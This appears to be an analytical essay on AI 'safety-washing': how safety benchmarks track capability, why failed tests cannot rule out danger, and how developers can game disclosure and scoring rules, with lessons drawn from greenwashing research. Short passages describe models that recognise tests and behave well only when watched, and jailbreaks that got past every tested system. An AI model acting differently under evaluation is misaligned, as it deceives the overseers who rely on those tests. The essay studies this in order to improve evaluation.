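For comparison, the general ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a developer could raise its scores on them just by training a larger model.

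A test's scoring formula can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it also rewards correct answers. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1%. A developer that used the Brier score to compare a new model with an older one could advertise better calibration when the new model was only more accurate.

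The study doesn't prove that improvements on these benchmarks are fake. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. A high correlation across different models also doesn't rule out a real safety technique, which researchers can test by comparing one model's results before and after applying it. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have one too. The figure of "around half" also depends on which benchmarks Ren and colleagues chose, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Their suggestion that researchers report each new safety test's correlation with capability is still good, because it would help readers judge what an improvement means.

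Later work has found another way capability can raise a safety score. Li and colleagues found that newer models recognise tests better, and they cite a 2025 paper by Chaudhary and others in which this ability grew predictably across four families of open models. If a model behaved well only when it recognised a test, its safety scores would improve as it got better at recognising them. This could affect even benchmarks that correlated weakly with capability in 2024. But Li and colleagues didn't measure this effect, and their results don't show whether the 2024 correlations still hold.

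### Finding a danger and ruling one out

A test can show much more convincingly that a dangerous ability is present than that it is absent. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used browser without expert guidance, and gave it the source code, web access and up to 64 subagents. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours, showing that it had the ability being tested.

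Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested Astra and saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra solved none of the seven challenges in Irregular's most difficult group. By the same arithmetic as before, no successes in seven independent attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%. Irregular's results don't contradict OpenAI's, because the targets and conditions differed. But a reader who saw only Irregular's results could easily have concluded that Astra couldn't break into well-protected software.

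Positive results can mislead too. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the model may have benefited from seeing some of them in training. To check, OpenAI tested Astra on flaws disclosed after its training data ended, and the model still did much better than its predecessor. A failure is harder to check, because testers would have to show that no untried prompt, tool or training method would have let the model succeed.

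Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and that a test reveals it in 70% of the models that have it and never in the others. The 21 models that succeed at the test all have the ability, but so do 9 of the 79 that fail. A model that fails therefore still has an 11% chance of having the ability. If better elicitation raised the test's detection rate to 95%, that chance would fall to about 2%. A developer that wants to use a failed test to show that a danger is absent should therefore present evidence of how often the test would have detected it.

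In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported Astra's 0% rate on the test based on the Hugging Face incident without mentioning the test's limits. In the system card, OpenAI explained that the test covered only two planted services during unusually hard hacking challenges. It correctly added that a zero rate "does not establish" that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

### Acting on imperfect tests

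Tests are still useful. In the invented example, a failed test cut the chance of danger from 30% to 11%, which a developer should take into account. Developers can also act on a test without treating it as proof. When OpenAI determined that Astra might reach the company's Critical level for cyberattacks, it encrypted the model's files, tightened access, introduced monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the model, and paused work that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI couldn't learn from the tests how likely a disastrous attack was, but it didn't need that number to see that the old safeguards were inadequate. Its later decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra was also based on tests.

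Comparisons between models can be more reliable than the scores themselves, because some flaws affect both models equally. In the coding simulation, Astra had 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol had 73, so Astra had 53% fewer. Astra also showed more awareness of being tested, which could have exaggerated the improvement. When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, though it doesn't account for awareness that the models never expressed.

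Models can improve on a test that they all still fail. The UK government reported that AISI's testers could get around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

Test results can also make a developer less confident. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in August because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If it had dismissed those incidents because they happened during tests, it would have kept its lower estimate.

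## How each rule changes the ways of safety-washing

The rules for giving credit influence which tests developers run and which promises they make. If only results count, a developer that wants to look safer than it is can run easy tests and leave out its failures. If promises count as well, it can make vague ones and drop them later. If a promise counts only together with its result, the developer can promise small things it is sure to do. If outsiders must check every claim, it can look for a weak standard and a friendly auditor.

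A developer can do all of this without lying. *Strategic Environmental Deception* (2026), a study of how polluting companies mislead their readers, notes that explicitly false claims are relatively rare because they carry legal risk. Managers can use vague language instead.

### Three developers and three scoring rules

Suppose Developer A publishes ten commitments and two results, each matching one of the commitments. Developer B publishes eight results, all favourable, and two commitments, each matched by a result. Developer C publishes five commitments and the result of each. C missed one commitment, having promised that its filter would block 95% of dangerous requests when it blocked 88%.

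| Scoring rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per result | 2 | **8** | 5 |
| One point per commitment or result | **12** | 10 | 10 |
| One point per commitment matched with its result | 2 | 2 | **5** |

Each rule ranks a different developer first, and none of the scores shows whose model is safest. C's filter could be better than B's, and B may never have tested its own.

If only results count, A would probably delete any commitment that might embarrass it later. It could also overtake B without running another test. If one of A's two results came from a long test covering eight subjects, A could report eight scores instead of one, for a total of nine results. B would add more tests that its model was sure to pass. C would gain by dropping its 95% target, since readers would then have nothing to compare the 88% with. It could then say that its filter "blocks the great majority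 of dangerous requests".

If promises and results counted equally, all three developers would write more promises. B or C could double its score to 20 by writing ten more. A could split its promise to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks into three. Each developer could also abandon a promise after earning a point for it, unless the rater came back to check.

If only matched pairs count, eight of A's commitments add nothing to its score. Some of these may be valuable, such as a three-year plan to secure its model weights or a promise to pause at a threshold that no model has reached. A would score better by replacing them with promises to publish reports it had nearly finished. B could write six commitments to match results it already had, raising its score from 2 to 8. A rater could prevent that by counting only promises made before the test, but B could then promise to repeat its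 eight tests next year, knowing its model would pass. C would be tempted to lower its filter target to 85%.

If only checked statements count, all three start at zero, and their scores depend on what they submit and who examines it. A could ask an auditor to confirm that its ten policies exist, which would be quick but give little evidence of whether the policies work. B could have its eight easy tests verified.

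Developers could also shop around for an auditor. Suppose a developer's case is borderline, and each auditor independently has a 30% chance of approving it. A developer that can consult four auditors before hiring one has a 76% chance of finding at least one who would approve. Every auditor in this example is honest, so a ban on financial ties between auditors and developers wouldn't solve the problem.

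### The incentive not to test

A developer may prefer not to know whether its model is dangerous. Suppose a test has a 30% chance of revealing a dangerous ability. A clean result would bring in $2 million of extra business, and a bad one would cost $10 million in delays and new safeguards. The expected value of running the test is:

0.7 × $2 million − 0.3 × $10 million = −$1.6 million

A developer that cared only about these sums wouldn't run the test. If the chance of a bad result were 10%, the expected value would be +$0.8 million and the developer would run it. The break-even point is about 17%, so the developer would test the models that were probably safe and leave the more worrying ones untested. The calculation leaves out the harm that an untested model might do. That harm is a good reason to test, but a company may expect other people to bear most of it.

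None of the four rules alone removes the incentive to skip a test. Under a results-only rule, a developer that skips the test loses only the credit for a clean result. A promise to pause strengthens the incentive, because a bad result would then oblige the developer to pause. Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic. Under a rule that credits matched pairs, the developer can avoid promising the test. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework won't object to a missing test if the framework never mentioned it.

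In this example, a penalty of more than $1.6 million would deter the developer from skipping the test. But the developer could respond with a weaker test. If the new test misses the ability two times out of three, the chance of a bad result falls to 10%, and running it becomes profitable. A duty to test therefore has to include a standard for how hard the testers must try.

### Evidence from environmental reports

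Clarkson, Li and colleagues (2008), in *Revisiting the relation between environmental performance and environmental disclosure*, compared what 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries wrote about the environment with how much they polluted. The researchers scored the companies' environmental reports on an index of 79 "hard" items, which outsiders could verify, and 16 "soft" items, which they could not. The Rotman School of Management's *Greenest Companies Disclose the Most* (2007) gives a company's statement that it has an environmental policy as an example of soft information. Its example of hard information is a comparison of the company's performance with industry averages.

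Cleaner companies disclosed more overall. Soft items also made up a smaller share of their disclosure scores, as Clarkson (2012) showed in *Environmental Performance, Economic Performance, and Environmental Disclosure*, a lecture on this research. The share was 34% for 61 good performers and 51% for 61 poor performers, although soft items made up only 17% of the index. This difference supports giving extra weight to claims that outsiders can check. It doesn't show that soft statements are a bad sign in themselves, because cleaner companies tended to score slightly higher on those too.

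The distinction between hard and soft information differs from the one between results and commitments. A company's progress against a published target counted as hard information, and a reader needs both the commitment and the result to judge it. In the invented example, commitments make up 83% of A's statements, 50% of C's and 20% of B's. A reader who trusted the developer with the smallest share of commitments would choose B, which may simply have picked easy tests.

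Companies can also mislead readers with hard information. A study of thousands of companies in 46 countries, summarised by LSE (2016), measured how far they reported many unimportant environmental indicators while omitting important ones. Companies were less likely to do this where civil society scrutinised them more. In a smaller study of 15 chemical companies, *Measuring corporate environmental performance* (2010), those with the most advanced reporting and management practices tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less well with regulations. This doesn't overturn the finding from 191 companies, but it is a good reason not to treat a high score for a written framework as evidence of safety.

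### Vague promises about the climate

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions, and reputation risk*, looked for vague promises in the annual reports of large listed companies. They used a language model to find climate commitments in 14,584 reports covering 2010 to 2020, and calculated an index for each report:

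cheap talk index = commitments without specific content ÷ all climate commitments

If seven of a company's ten climate commitments contain nothing measurable, the company scores 0.7. In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues say that climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the period, while the ratio of vague commitments to specific ones grew by almost 80%.

Companies that joined voluntary climate schemes were no more precise than others. After adjusting for finances, country and industry, Bingler and colleagues found that supporters of a set of climate-reporting guidelines scored about 4 percentage points higher on the index, meaning their disclosures were vaguer. Companies that had announced an independently verified emissions target scored about the same as others. Only companies that a coalition of investors had singled out for direct pressure scored lower, by about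 4 points. These are correlations, and the investors may have chosen companies that differed in other ways. Still, a rating that gave AI developers points for signing a pledge could easily reward the same kind of vagueness.

The link between vague promises and later behaviour is less clear. Bingler and colleagues found that companies with vaguer promises increased their total emissions more from 2017 to 2020, but found no such link over the whole period from 2010 to 2020. Vague wording is a good reason to withhold credit for a promise, but not strong evidence that the company will behave badly.

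### Companies that go quiet

Stricter policing of claims can lead companies to make fewer of them. *Greenwash*, by Lyon and Maxwell, models a company that chooses what to disclose and an activist who may punish it for publishing good news while hiding bad news. In the model, more pressure from the activist discourages misleading claims but leads some companies to disclose less.

Canada had a similar experience with a 2024 law requiring companies to back up their environmental claims. *From greenwashing to greenhushing*, in National Magazine, reports that Pathways Alliance, a group of the six largest oil sands producers, removed all its environmental claims from its website days before the law took effect. The Royal Bank of Canada later dropped a commitment to facilitate $500 billion of sustainable finance and blamed the law. Jennifer Quaid, a law professor, called that explanation a cover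 and suggested the bank's reasons may have been commercial and political.

Wren Montgomery, who studies greenwashing, argues in Corporate Knights' *Are corporate claims of ‘greenhushing’ just more greenwashing?* that many of the newly silent companies had merely stopped making claims they couldn't support. That would be a success for the law. Montgomery and colleagues also interviewed more than 50 wine companies that did good environmental work without advertising it. The companies kept quiet mainly because customers might confuse them with the many companies making false claims, not because they feared strict laws. If careful AI developers feel the same way, policing safety-washing could eventually make them more willing to publish.

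Statistical evidence also suggests that good performers disclose less, but it is fragile. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* (2026) scored 1,512 companies from 2003 to 2022 on what they did internally and what they communicated. Disclosure rose with internal action up to a point and then fell, and the fall began at a lower level of action among companies with no recent controversies. The proposed explanation is that a trusted company gains little from more publicity and risks a lot if critics find a fault. But the turning point ranged from 0.45 to 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the statistical controls. The average company scored 0.41, so a turning point of 0.80 would mean that only the most active companies cut back on disclosure, while 0.45 would mean that a large share do. In some versions of the analysis, disclosure never fell.

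Surveys by the climate consultancy South Pole are often cited as evidence of a trend. They found that about a quarter of more than 1,400 companies were keeping quiet about their climate work, but NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing* points out that nobody independently checked the answers.

Companies also complain that policing claims is expensive. Canada loosened its law in March 2026 and no longer requires claims about a business's environmental benefits to be supported by an internationally recognised method, according to Osler, a law firm. The government had said that the rules created uncertainty for investors. But investors seemed less worried about a proposed European law that would have required outside verification of environmental claims. *From Symbolic to Substantive Legitimacy* (Dutordoir, Struyfs and van Brenk, 2026) examined share prices on six dates when news made the law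 more likely to pass. It found no significant average effect, and companies previously caught greenwashing did relatively well. Investors may have thought that credible claims were worth the cost, or doubted that the law would pass. In June 2025 the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

The Canadian case suggests combining any ban on misleading claims about AI with a duty to disclose. California does this for large developers, so they can't avoid the ban by publishing nothing. They can still say less about anything the law doesn't specifically require them to disclose, such as early research on a risk that nobody yet knows how to test.

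### Where the comparison with AI fails

Clarkson and colleagues could compare companies' words with government data on toxic releases. Nobody has equivalent data on how dangerous AI models are, so researchers can't yet find out whether developers with more checkable disclosures are safer. Also, only about a dozen frontier developers have safety frameworks, which is too few for the statistical methods used in the environmental studies.

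Pollution also happens every year, while the worst AI risks may happen only once or never. A company that promises to halve its emissions will eventually publish a figure that shows whether it did, but a developer that promises to pause at a dangerous threshold may not reach it for years, and until then readers will learn little about whether it would keep its word. Specific wording is also less informative about AI safety than about emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is the same for every company, whereas a precise score on a safety test could come from a very easy test.

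Silence from an AI developer is harder to interpret than silence about emissions, because some AI disclosures could help an attacker and emissions figures rarely could. Customers may also put less pressure on AI developers than on companies that report emissions. Chae and colleagues examined 500 popular open models and found that downloads were almost unrelated to how much the documentation covered safety and governance.

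The environmental evidence is a better guide to how companies write than to how dangerous their products are. Polluters responded to pressure by changing their wording, choosing favorable indicators or saying less. An AI developer could do any of these more easily because outsiders have less data to check its claims against.

### Rules that are harder to game

Each form of gaming has a partial remedy, and most of the remedies need someone other than the developer to set or apply the standard.

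| Form of gaming | Remedy | What a developer might still do |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | A required core of tests, updated every few months, with a minimum level of effort | Train the model for those tests |
| Omitted failures | Registration of tests in advance, and a report of every run | Run private trials before registering |
| Avoiding a test | A penalty for missing a required test | Neglect risks outside the required core |
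| Vague promises | No credit without a date, a trigger or a measurable outcome | Promise something precise but trivial |
| Promises written after the result | Credit only for promises published before the test | Promise to repeat a test it has already passed |
| Narrow promises | More points for promises that address serious risks | Argue about which risks are serious |
| Friendly auditors | A regulator assigns the auditor, and a second auditor repeats a random sample of the work | Lobby for weaker audit standards |

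*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) argues that disclosure rules work only if government agencies have the expertise to identify and verify the relevant information. An agency without that expertise might update the required tests too slowly, and developers would soon pass them all.

Reporting a bad result should never leave a developer worse off than hiding it. Suppose Developer C earns one point for each of its four successes. If a rater deducts a point for the failed filter, C scores 3 by reporting the failure and 4 by leaving it out. If the rater instead gives a point for reporting the failure, C scores 5 by reporting it and 4 by leaving it out. A rater that doesn't want to reward failure could give no points for the failed result and deduct one for a missing result, so C scores 4 if it reports and 3 if it doesn't. Under either of these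 last two systems, C would still have to fix the filter if its framework required that before release. Courts could similarly reduce penalties for developers that promptly disclose a problem, without excusing any harm it caused.

American securities law offers some evidence that a duty to report bad news can work. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report important cybersecurity incidents within four business days. Strauss and colleagues say that these disclosures are now much more timely and comparable. They credit strong enforcement as well as the rule, and note that companies had received more than a decade of official guidance before the rule took effect.

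The best remedy for abandoned promises is a public list that shows what happened to each one. It would go further than a changelog, which doesn't record whether the company did what it said. It would also go further than Anthropic's page of old roadmap goals, because it would cover the safety framework and any public pledges. Part of such a list for Developer A might look like this:

| Promise | Due | Status | Evidence |
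|---|---|---|---|
| Publish biology test results with every new model | Each release | Kept twice, missed once | Two system cards |
| Complete an outside security audit | June | Missed; new date is March | None |
| Pause training if a model crosses the biology threshold | When triggered | Not triggered; last tested in May | Test report |
| Pause training if a model crosses the cyber threshold | When triggered | Unknown; not tested this year | None |
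| Delete model weights that it can't protect | When triggered | Withdrawn in January | Company's explanation |
| "Consider further safeguards where appropriate" | None | Too vague to assess | None |

The list would separate promises whose triggers haven't occurred from those whose triggers the developer hasn't tested for. Otherwise, a developer could seem to keep its promise to pause by never looking for the danger. Withdrawn promises would stay on the list permanently, with the reason and the date. A regulator or rater should decide each promise's status, because a developer would be tempted to mark a missed promise as "updated".

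A developer with a complete list may look worse at first than one that keeps poor records. Akyildirim (2026) found that reports of greenwashing rose after countries made environmental and social disclosure mandatory, especially where outside scrutiny was stronger, because outsiders could detect more of it. Regulators should therefore require the list from every large developer at the same time, so that publishing first doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage.

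Raters should also avoid reducing the list to the percentage of promises kept. Developer A could raise its percentage by promising to publish twenty reports it had already written. A developer that kept twenty such promises and abandoned only its promise to pause would score 95%.
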